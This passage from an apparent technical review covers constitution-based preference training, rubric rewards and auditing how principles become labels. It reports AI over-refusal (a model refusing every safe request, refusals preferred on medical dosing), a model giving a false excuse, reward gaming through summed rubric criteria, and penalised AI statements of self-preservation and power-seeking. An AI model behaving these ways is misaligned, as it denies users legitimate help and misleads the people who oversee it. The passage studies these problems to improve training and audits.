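The revision stage creates another problem for DPO. A model trained on revised responses will often refuse in both responses of a pair, and Razin and colleagues showed that training on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less often. One remedy is to filter out similar pairs. Another is to pair each original response with the revision already produced in the revision stage. In *Thomson* (2026), experts edited or rewrote a model's answers according to a constitution, and three open models rewrote further answers in the same way. The rewritten answer was used as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

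Such pairs differ by design and need no judge to compare them. However, DPO may also train the policy to repeat phrases that the rewriting model overuses.

### What a small team has to pay for

A project with 10,000 revised responses and 5,000 labelled pairs needs about 40,000 pieces of text, because each revised response requires a draft, a critique and a revision, and each pair requires two responses. At Banerjee and colleagues' generation costs, the text would probably cost less than $20. At less than a cent per label, the judge would cost under $50, or under $100 if it labels each pair in both orders. Training would add a few dollars.

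The principles are likely to cost more than everything else combined, because people have to write them, check the results and revise them. The hospital's $500 buys a little over three hours of a doctor's time. The doctor could use that time to write a page of principles that a judge could apply to thousands of pairs, instead of labelling a few comparisons.

Principles can also give the judge knowledge that it lacks. If a principle states which drug patients with kidney failure must avoid, the judge only has to check whether each answer follows it. Principles written in three hours would not cover every situation, and the judge would still have to guess where none applied.

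### Zhang's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) describes a project of this size. Zhang started with a Llama 3-8B model that had already been through SFT on general instructions. The model drafted, critiqued and revised responses to harmful questions from HH-RLHF using Anthropic's published principles, and Zhang then trained it on 10,000 of the revisions. GPT-4o labelled 5,000 pairs of new responses for DPO.

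| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first question | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up question | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The model became much safer, but some of its answers ended by repeating the same polite closing sentences. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. He concluded that small models may be unable to improve themselves this way because their output is too poor to learn from.

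The experiment does not test that conclusion because it includes no larger model and no run on cleaned data. A short script could have removed the emojis, and a second run would have cost little. Bad training data is the simpler explanation for the repetition, but the model's size may also have contributed, because a stronger model might have written cleaner revisions.

The lower MT-Bench score may instead be due to a lack of helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful answers into the SFT data and human helpfulness labels into the preference data, whereas Zhang describes only harmful questions in both stages. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that a much larger model, with 175 billion parameters, grew evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning without helpfulness data, while a version whose reward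 model had also learned from 97,706 human helpfulness comparisons did not. A small team can avoid much of this risk by including everyday prompts and having the judge label those pairs for helpfulness.

Zhang's example pair shows two further weaknesses. The question was about the most effective bank robbers in history. One response claimed that answering would take an immense amount of research, and the other explained that bank robbery is a serious crime. GPT-4o preferred the first, even though its excuse is false. The principle drawn for this pair covered toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, which hardly applies to either response. Drawing principles at random produces some labels like this, and a team could get fewer of them by choosing a relevant principle for each prompt.

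### Can small models criticise their own answers?

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) studied the revision step alone, without training any model on the results. They suppressed refusals in four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing one direction from each model's internal activations. Each model then drafted, critiqued and revised its answers to 90 harmful prompts.

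The two models based on Llama produced far fewer harmful answers after revision. One of them, which DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering, produced none in several categories of harm. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved little, mostly because they failed to identify the harm when critiquing their answers. Some critiques contained suggestions for making a harmful answer more effective.

The method used to suppress refusals may explain much of this difference. It hardly changed the Llama models' results on other tests, but Qwen's accuracy in judging everyday moral situations fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An undamaged Qwen model might criticise itself much better.

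Qwen still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. Recognising the safer of two answers may therefore be easier for a small model than finding faults in one answer, so the comparison stage may suit small models better than the revision stage. A team can check the quality of a model's revisions by reading 50 or 100 of them before training on any. It should also look for the other common failure in this study, in which Llama 3.1 spotted the problem but only added a warning to the harmful text.

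### General and specific principles

Constitutions range from about ten sentences to the 35 articles used in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles did not significantly affect how harmless the revisions were, though they expected a longer list to produce more varied responses.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether one general idea could replace a list of specific rules. They looked at five kinds of statement that an assistant might make, including those expressing a desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication. They trained two reward models on the same questions and responses, changing only the constitution the judge used to label them. The first constitution had four specific principles for each kind of statement, and the second had nine general principles, all of them versions of doing what is best for humanity.

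At 175 billion parameters, the general principles worked almost as well as the specific ones for some kinds of statement. They worked badly for statements in which an AI insists on having its own identity, and the reward model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. This is understandable, because it is not obvious how such a claim would harm humanity. A team that cares about a behaviour with no clear link to a general value needs a specific principle for it.

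Reward models with 52 billion parameters or fewer learned little about these subtle statements from the general principles, although they learned to recognise ordinary harmful content. This size threshold is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable at the same size.

Reward models learned more from pairs written by a 6.4-billion-parameter model than from those written by 22- or 175-billion-parameter models, possibly because the small model's responses were more varied. A small budget is better spent on the judge than on the model that writes the responses.

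General principles are quick to write, but they leave more of the decision to the judge model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model's training data to the precedents that guide a human judge. By this analogy, the practical meaning of "best for humanity" comes largely from data that the team did not choose and usually cannot inspect. Kundu and colleagues themselves call this a significant drawback.

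### Using existing law as a constitution

*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) used 14 articles of the French Penal Code instead of newly written principles. Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorted each harmful prompt into one or more of five themes: discrimination, violence, fraud, abuse of a vulnerable person and disclosure of confidential information. The model under test then received the matching articles and revised its draft once. For comparison, it also revised the draft four times using principles drawn at random from Anthropic's set. The table shows the share of responses to 1,000 prompts that GPT-5 judged harmful.

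| Model | Draft | Anthropic's principles | Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

The legal version also took less than half the time, which is unsurprising with one round of revision instead of four.

The two versions differed in more than their constitutions. The legal version always used articles relevant to the prompt, while the other drew principles at random. The legal version's revision request was also much stricter and ruled out anything that could encourage harm, even in fiction. Either difference could explain the gain of 8 to 11 points, even if the laws contributed nothing. The team also removed prompts that fitted none of the five themes, about a fifth of the original collection. A narrow set of laws would be weakest on those prompts.

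It is also unclear how useful the safer answers were. The judges were supposed to give each method a score that took usefulness into account, but every score equals the share of answers judged harmless, so usefulness seems not to have affected the totals. The experiment also included no harmless prompts, so it could not detect unnecessary refusals.

The method is still attractive for a team with a suitable text. The hospital could use its treatment guidelines or a professional code of ethics, which experts have already written and debated. The hospital would need to test the effect on each principle separately. *MedConstBench* (2026) scored ten models on four principles of medical ethics under four constitutions, and no constitution improved the scores for all four principles. Scores for respecting patients' choices and for fairness changed most, while the score for acting in the patient's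 interest was already high and barely changed.

Delage and colleagues left the model unchanged, so their system has to draft, critique and revise every answer. *Reflect* (2026) works the same way. This may be cheaper than training for a service with few users, but with many users the extra 30 to 50 seconds per answer would soon cost more than a training run.

### Open Character Training: a constitution combined with DPO

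Anthropic's principles are instructions for judging a response. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) instead wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, such as a humorous, loving or sarcastic assistant. They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on each character.

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and answers each prompt in character to produce the chosen response. The small model answers without the constitution to produce the rejected response, so the method does not need a judge to label the pairs. The prompts come from a public dataset and from a new set related to each statement, which made training much more efficient. This stage used about 6 million tokens of data per model and character.

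After DPO, the small model writes about itself. It generates 10,000 answers to ten requests, such as one for a biography describing its values, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these transcripts, which total about 8 million tokens, is meant to teach the model details of the character that are not in the constitution. Even at $10 per million tokens, generating the text for both stages would cost about $140. The actual cost would be somewhat higher because GLM also generates reasoning that is not included in the training data.

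The team tested how firmly the models had learned their characters by starting a conversation with an answer from the original model and then asking the trained model for more. A classifier predicted the character from the reply. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was higher after both stages than after DPO alone, rising from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

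GLM also judged the fully trained models more coherent than models that only had the constitution in their prompt. The trained models' win rate was 89% for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, which is close to a tie. GLM had written the chosen responses, so it may have favoured models that learned to write like it.

Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, except with a character designed to mislead users. That holds for most of their benchmarks, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the character devoted to humanity's flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving character. Both drops are far larger than the margin of error. A team using this method should test factual accuracy separately, particularly if the model will give medical or legal advice.

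The results also weaken the case for a size limit in Zhang's experiment. Models no larger than Zhang's learned from a constitution without collapsing when a larger model wrote the first set of responses. Even the transcripts that the small models wrote about themselves improved the results, although the team found that transcripts of the models talking to themselves were more varied and made collapse less severe.

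### A constitution against a few hundred labels

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a constitution with small labelled datasets. The aim was to make models cautious about money to a precise degree. Such a model should choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100, but give up a guaranteed $5 for a 75% chance of $600.

The constitutions contained 8 to 13 statements. The model in training answered 960 open-ended prompts, while a frozen copy with the constitution in its prompt computed the probability of each token. Training moved the first model's probabilities towards those of the copy, so nobody had to label responses. The alternatives were SFT on 1,000 worked answers and DPO on 600 pairs, both using data in the same format as the main test.

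Training with the constitution worked about as well as training on labelled data on the main test, even though the constitution's prompts never used the test's format. When the researchers changed the format, the two Qwen models trained with the best constitution chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for training on labelled data. With two Gemma models, labelled data worked as well or better. The Qwen figures are for the best of 12 constitutions, so a team that wrote only one should expect lower accuracy.

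In all four models, statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than instructions about what to do in a given situation. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The choice of model and the amount of training mattered more than the wording or the examples. The Gemma models hardly changed over the first few million tokens and then improved sharply, so a short trial run could have led a team to reject a constitution that worked.

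## What an audit against written principles requires of each method

A written constitution seems to make a model easier to check, because an outsider can read what the developer wanted. The argument that outsiders can audit such a model has four premises:

1. The developer has published the complete text that it trained the model to follow.
2. An outsider can trace each training label to that text.
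3. The text settles which of two responses is better.
4. The trained model behaves as the text requires.

If the developer also used unpublished rules, the auditor is checking the model against the wrong text. A model may satisfy the fourth premise without the second, since it can follow a rule that no label taught it. But then the auditor can't tell where the good behaviour came from or whether the next round of training will preserve it. The auditor can test the first two premises using documents and training records, but the other two need experiments with readers and with the trained model.

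### One question about medicine, five records

Suppose a user asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. Response A gives the usual limit for a healthy adult, eight tablets in 24 hours with at least four hours between doses, and warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. Response B apologises, declines to discuss doses and suggests asking a pharmacist. The training data favours B, and an auditor who thinks A is better wants to know why.

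| Record | What the auditor can read | What the auditor can dispute | How the developer can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crowdworker's bare choice | The question, both responses and the choice | Only the choice itself | Ask other people to choose |
| A choice under written guidelines | The guidelines as well | Whether B fits the guidelines | Relabel the pair, or rewrite the guidelines and relabel every pair they affect |
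| An AI label from the instruction "which is better?" | The judge's name, prompt and probabilities | The choice, and any bias that reruns reveal | Change the judge or the instruction and rerun it |
| A Constitutional AI label | The principle drawn for this pair as well | Whether the principle applies, and whether it favours B | Reword or replace the principle and rerun the judge |
| A score for each rule | A verdict and a weight for every rule | Any single verdict, rule or weight | Change that item and recalculate the score |

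The crowdworker may have believed that chatbots should not discuss doses, disliked the length of A or clicked the wrong button. The choice alone fits all these explanations equally well. With thousands of such pairs, an auditor could use Movva and colleagues' method to find out whether crowdworkers generally chose refusals to answer medical questions, but would have no written standard to compare the result with.

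Developers often train with DPO on data that records only which response the labeller preferred. The dataset can also store the principle, the version of the guidelines or the labeller's reasons, although the training program does not use them. The text available to an auditor therefore depends on how the team produced and recorded its labels, not on DPO.

If the labels are well documented, DPO training is easier to trace than reinforcement learning because every update comes from a recorded preference pair. By contrast, most of the prompts used for reinforcement learning in the original Constitutional AI had no label for an auditor to inspect.

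### Guidelines for annotators as a written standard

The choice of B looks like a mistake under Ouyang and colleagues' instructions for labelling training data, which put helpfulness first. Their instructions for the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which makes B easier to defend. The auditor therefore needs the version in force when the labeller chose. Even then, the record doesn't show which instruction the labeller had in mind.

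*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which some annotators filled a gap in their instructions with their own assumptions. When ranking responses about self-harm, they preferred those with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

Another failure was harder to see in individual labels. Annotators collected four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The team asked for varied responses but didn't specify how often to include a refusal as a bad response to a safe request. Only a third of the safe requests had such an example, so the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. The first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the team's evaluation, although the safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training set.

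An auditor who compared each of those labels with the guidelines might have found no errors, so the auditor also has to count what the dataset contains. For the paracetamol question, it would help to know how many medical questions have a refusal paired with a good answer, and how often the refusal is preferred. Mu and colleagues fixed their data by replacing one of the weaker responses to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

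### What an auditor can do with an AI label

AI labels have one clear advantage over human labels because an auditor can repeat the judgement under different conditions. The auditor might reverse the order of the responses, or delete an apology from the preferred response and see whether the judge switches to the other. Each test costs less than a cent, but the auditor needs access to the same version of the judge, which may become unavailable when its owner releases a new one.

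If the judge is asked only "Which is better?", the auditor cannot show that the label breaks a standard, because the question contains none. A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" gives the auditor a basis for challenging the label. The judge may have preferred a response that advises asking a pharmacist because that advice can hardly cause an overdose. The auditor could reply that a person who gets no answer may guess the dose. Mu and colleagues criticise principles of this kind for leaving the judge too much freedom to decide what counts as harmful. But the auditor can see that the wording is part of the problem and propose a replacement, such as a principle against withholding standard dosing information.

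Sometimes a principle is irrelevant to the prompt. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of a rule about protecting animals applied to a conversation about cybercrime, and describes a simple way of scoring that limits the effect of such rules. A judge model answers whether a response follows a rule, and the score is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No". When the rule is irrelevant, both probabilities are low, so the score is close to zero.

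Suppose a relevant rule gets 85% for "Yes" and 10% for "No", while an irrelevant one gets 4% and 1%. If the program rescales each pair to add up to 100%, "Yes" gets 89% and 80%, so the two rules look similar. In the original probabilities, the differences between "Yes" and "No" are 75 points and 3 points. If the developer stores those probabilities, an auditor could easily pick out the labels whose principle probably did not apply.

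### Gaps in Constitutional AI's record

In the original version by Bai and colleagues, each comparison used one of 16 principles drawn at random. If the judge would choose B under 12 of them and A under four, the label depends partly on chance, and the auditor needs to know which principle was drawn. Without that record, the auditor can run the judge on a pair under all 16. Checking every harmlessness comparison this way would take about 2.9 million judgements, but a random sample of 1,000 pairs would take 16,000 and cost less than $160.

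The human helpfulness labels are a larger gap, because none of them is based on a written principle. An ordinary question about paracetamol would probably have been among the helpfulness data, so the auditor would again have only a human's choice to examine, even though the developer had published a constitution.

Bai and colleagues published their principles and some example outputs, but not the full set of AI-labelled comparisons, so outsiders can't check how the judge applied the principles across the dataset. A complete record would include each pair, the principle drawn for it, the judge's version and probabilities, and the full prompt with any worked examples. A small team can store all of this in a few extra columns at almost no cost.

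### Scores without reasons

If the training records are missing, an auditor with access to a reward model can still use it to score responses. Suppose it gives response A 1.2 and response B, which includes an apology, 2.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means a 69% chance that a labeller would prefer B. If deleting the apology lowers B's score to 1.1, the apology explains why B scored higher.

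DPO's implicit reward allows the same test. If β = 0.1 and training has lowered A's log-probability by 4 and raised B's by 4, their implicit rewards are −0.4 and 0.4, again a gap of 0.8. The auditor needs both the trained policy and the reference model to calculate this. Outsiders can run the test if the developer has released both models, but not if they can only chat with the trained one.

Neither method gives a reason for a score. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo describes how a human judge explains a decision and later judges draw on that explanation in new cases. A reward model returns only a number. Editing the responses can show that an apology affects the score, but not which labels led the model to score apologies higher or whether any principle called for them.

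### Scoring each rule separately

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, which Mu and colleagues introduced in 2024, keep the rules separate during reinforcement learning. A program first sorts each request into a category, and the category determines whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or decline with sympathy. A language model then estimates the probability that each of several simple statements about the response is true, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response refuses". The total reward is

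score from a helpfulness reward model + sum of (weight × probability) over the statements

For requests that the model should answer, suppose a refusal has a weight of −2 and compliance a weight of 1.

| | Helpfulness score | Probability of refusal | Probability of compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.47 |
| Response B | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −1.14 |

The published version uses about 20 such features for each type of response. B should lose here by a wide margin. If B won, the auditor could look for the step that went wrong. This is most likely the first step, where the program may have misclassified the question as one about self-harm, for which the rules call for a sympathetic refusal. Such mistakes are common enough to matter, since human labellers agreed with 85% of the program's decisions that the model should comply with a request.

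Researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to refine the instructions for judging the statements. They fitted the weights in a few minutes on a laptop, using machine-made examples with four responses of known quality for each prompt. Changing a rule is therefore much quicker than collecting new human labels, though the policy still needs retraining. Verdicts on individual statements also have to be accurate. The largest judge model was right 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

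The team compared three models of about the size of GPT-4, with researchers judging the responses.

| Training data | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 combines the first two columns. Training with the rules produced far fewer unnecessary refusals than training with human labels, but the responses were somewhat less safe. The rules' F1 lead over the model with no safety training is only 1.3 points, about the size of the statistical error. But on a harder public set of unsafe requests, the rules raised the share of responses without unsafe content from 69% to 96%.

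The method satisfies the second premise better than Constitutional AI does, because an auditor can see how each rule affected a score. But the total also includes an ordinary reward model's score, which comes without reasons. The first premise also fails for OpenAI's products, because although Mu and colleagues released their code and rules, they describe the rules as a simplified example that does not reflect any real policy.

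### Rubrics written for each prompt

Rules about refusals are of little use for judging whether a medical answer is good. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each of about 20,000 medical prompts its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A language model wrote the criteria from a reference answer and marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model then checked the policy's responses against the criteria, and each response's reward was the share of the criteria's total weight that it earned.

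A rubric for the paracetamol question might look like this, using the study's weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Says to leave at least four hours between doses | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Warns about other products with paracetamol | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 0.3 | No | Yes |
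| Share of total weight | | 0.89 | 0.11 |

An auditor can dispute any line of this table. For example, a doctor could object that the limit is too high for some patients, and the developer could then add a criterion about body weight or liver disease and rescore the responses.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with a less transparent method, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. An auditor can read the criteria but cannot see which ones lowered a response's score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way with machine-written rubrics scored 35.9%. It scored 23.9% when trained with scores from a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so the machine-written ones were at least as useful, provided the model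 writing them had a reference answer.

The dataset is public, but its 20,000 rubrics contain between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria, too many for any outsider to read. No group of doctors debated them as a hospital would debate its treatment guidelines. A short list that applies to every prompt would be far easier to audit. When Gunjal and colleagues tried one, with criteria such as "the response is concise", it did worse because it missed what each question needed. But *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that reusable criteria drawn from recurring features of good medical answers performed about as well as rubrics people wrote for each prompt.

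### Sound criteria can add up to a bad reward

When scores for separate criteria are added up, easy points can make up for a serious omission. A third response to the paracetamol question could leave out the limit, meet the other three criteria and still earn 1.7 of the 2.7 available points, a score of 0.63. The judge may even give it credit for the missing limit. *MetaRubric* (2026) finds that judges tend to give high scores for a criterion when the required information is missing.

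*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much damage this can do. It reports on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical rubrics and scored on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by doctors, about whether the response makes the right decision for the user.

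| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on separate criteria, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on separate criteria wrote answers four times as long as before that training. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both doctors' criteria for that case, one of which prohibited burying the referral in a long text. Shortening the answers by 42% did not improve appropriateness, so length alone was not the problem.

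In the grouped version, a response gets credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the first three paracetamol criteria formed one group, the score of the response without the limit would fall from 0.63 to 0.11. Grouping recovered part of the loss, but the model still scored well below its starting point on appropriateness. A language model did all the scoring, so the figures do not show how doctors would have rated the answers.

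An auditor who read every criterion might have approved all of them, because the fault lay in how the reward combined them. The study found this fault without training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Merely rewording an answer changed the reward by about 1 point. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. Any outsider with access to the rubric and the judge could run this test, so an audit should cover the formula that combines the criteria as well as their wording.

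### What the US audit commitments cover

Outside audits are now official policy in the United States, though not audits of this kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

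According to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls work. Those controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. The reported terms do not mention preference labels, constitutions or rubrics. Monitoring alignment during training could include checking labels against a published text, but a company could probably meet the commitment without showing its auditor any preference pairs.

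The accord also does not define who may carry out an audit or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm might assess controls it had helped to design, or agree to a scope that leaves out major risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules. The objection also applies to audits of training data, because an auditor who sees only the labels the developer selects cannot tell whether the rest of the dataset follows the same principles.

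## Whether the same principles yield the same labels

An audit requires a written text that settles which of two responses is better, so different readers who apply it to the same pair should choose the same response. Readers using short lists of principles often disagree. Switching to another judge model, or just combining the principles differently, changes about a quarter of the decisions. Definitions hundreds of lines long produce much closer agreement, but the best evidence for them comes from classifying harmful content rather than comparing responses.

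### Extracting principles from existing labels

One way to test a list of principles is to see whether a judge can use it to reproduce existing labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) builds a method around this test. Constitutional AI turns principles into labels, and this method does the reverse. It could summarise an old DPO dataset as a short list of principles that fits the recorded choices.

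1. A language model sees a pair and its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response.
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to each pair. It votes for one of the responses or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that rarely apply or don't help to predict the labels. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the best.

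To reconstruct a label, a judge model reads the finished list and the two responses, but not the original label, and picks one of the responses. The reconstruction is correct if it matches the original labeller's choice. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

A high score doesn't prove that the principles helped, because the judge model may already prefer the same responses as the labellers. On human labels from AlpacaEval, GPT-4o did about as well without principles as with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels. GPT-4o extracted principles from 65 reversed pairs and used them to reconstruct 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without principles. Given the same principles, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance.

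The method can also expose habits that a developer may not want a model to learn. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to 12% of the AlpacaEval pairs and matched the human choice in 73% of those. This doesn't show that anyone deliberately chose responses for their lists, since the better answers may have contained more lists.

Very different lists of principles can also fit the same labels. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) extracted one list from PRISM with DeepSeek v3.1 and another with GPT-4o mini. Each list reconstructed about 66% of the test labels. The DeepSeek list included showing an understanding of the user's concern and staying in character, while the GPT list included inviting further discussion and giving practical advice about cash flow. An auditor who read only one list could be misled about what the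 annotators valued.

### How well principles reconstruct human choices

Clifford and colleagues split the process into three roles: finding the principles, applying each one to a pair, and combining the resulting votes into a label. A judge model that reads the whole list applies and combines the principles in one step, so an auditor can't see how it weighed them, whereas a majority vote is easy to check by counting.

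The team used pairs from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six models, which gave 18 set-ups. Each list had 30 principles. They also tried a refined procedure that discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples of where they succeed and fail. The table shows the average share of held-out labels that each method reconstructed.

| How the principles become a label | Original principles | Refined principles |
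|---|---|---|
| A judge model reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |

A score of 65% is better than it looks, because human labels are noisy. If one label in four goes against the majority view, as the agreement rate for Anthropic's helpfulness data suggests, even a perfect account of the majority's criteria would score only 75%. However, the comparison doesn't include a judge given no principles. Findeis and colleagues' result on ordinary AlpacaEval labels suggests that such a judge might do about as well, so it is unclear how much the lists of principles contributed.

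With the same original principles, the judge and the majority vote chose the same response 73% of the time, which rose to 78% after the principles were refined. Two unrelated methods with the same accuracies as these would agree about 53% of the time. Sharing the principles therefore affected the labels, but more than a quarter of the original labels depended on how the principles were combined.

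An audit of this kind is cheap. Clifford and colleagues estimate that the results in their paper cost $250 in model use, or about $7 for each of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and procedure. The auditor should set some pairs aside for testing, because the majority vote with the original principles scored almost nine points higher on the training pairs than on new ones.

### When two principles conflict

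The paracetamol question shows how the choice of rule can decide a label. Response A gives the daily limit, and response B declines and suggests asking a pharmacist. Suppose a list contains these principles, with the share of past labels that each one predicted correctly:

- Prefer the response that answers the question (60%).
- Prefer the response with specific details (60%).
- Prefer the response that is less likely to contribute to harm (65%).

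The first two principles favour A. We assume that the model applying the principles decides that the third favours B, because someone might misuse information about doses. An editor might also merge the first two principles, since they overlap, which would leave two principles in conflict. The table assumes that the merged principle also has an accuracy of 60%.

| Rule | Three principles | After merging |
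|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A, by 2 to 1 | Tie |
| Most accurate principle decides | B | B |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | A, by 0.81 to 0.62 | B, by 0.62 to 0.41 |
| One principle drawn at random | A two times in three | A half the time |
| A judge reads the whole list | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

The weights are log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), so a principle that is right half the time has zero weight. Merging the overlapping principles reverses the weighted result, although the list still expresses the same values. A program can also learn the weights from data, as *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) does for preferences between images. That method also removes criteria that add little, which reduces double counting.

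Constitutional AI's original method draws one principle for each comparison, so no label requires weighing one principle against another. Conflicting principles instead produce opposite labels on similar pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs learns a compromise that depends on how many principles the constitution happens to include on each side.

Such conflicts are common. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, sorted pairs from two safety datasets by whether the relevant principles agreed, conflicted or favoured neither response. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), the principles conflicted or none was decisive in a large portion of the data. Annotators also disagreed on some pairs where all the relevant principles favoured the same response. Publishing the rule for combining principles would therefore settle many labels that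 the principles alone leave open, but it wouldn't make annotators follow the principles.

### Different models reading the same words

Models can disagree about which response a single principle favours, even before their votes are combined. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, when two models both considered a principle relevant, they voted for the same response 72% of the time. Refinement raised this only to 73%. A model that repeated the task agreed with itself 81% of the time, so much of the disagreement between models probably comes from inconsistency within each model.

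Agreement also depends on which models are compared. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time on the original principles, almost as often as a model agreed with itself. Pairs that included GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model, agreed only 65% to 67% of the time. These figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that an auditor with a capable model could reproduce most of a developer's votes without using the same judge.

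Broad principles produce more disagreement. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five open models whether ordinary chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the majority in more than half of the conversations. This measure is strict, because five judges who each gave the majority answer 87% of the time would be unanimous only about half the time.

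The wording of the rules probably also increased disagreement. Anthropic wrote them for choosing between two responses, and the team turned them into requirements. One rule requires a response to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit, and in more than 85% of conversations the models did not all agree about it. It is hard to say whether a soup recipe meets that requirement, but it may be easier to say which of two recipes comes closer.

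Instructions to interpret a rule in a particular way, such as narrowly or according to its purpose, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. The best instruction varied by rule, so a developer would have to test them for each rule.

### Definitions hundreds of lines long

Another approach is to write down the answers to borderline cases. Berlin and Swanda (2026) did this for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They work for Cisco, which sells systems that detect such content, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their task was simpler than comparing two responses, because a judge only had to decide whether a conversation contained harmful intent or content.

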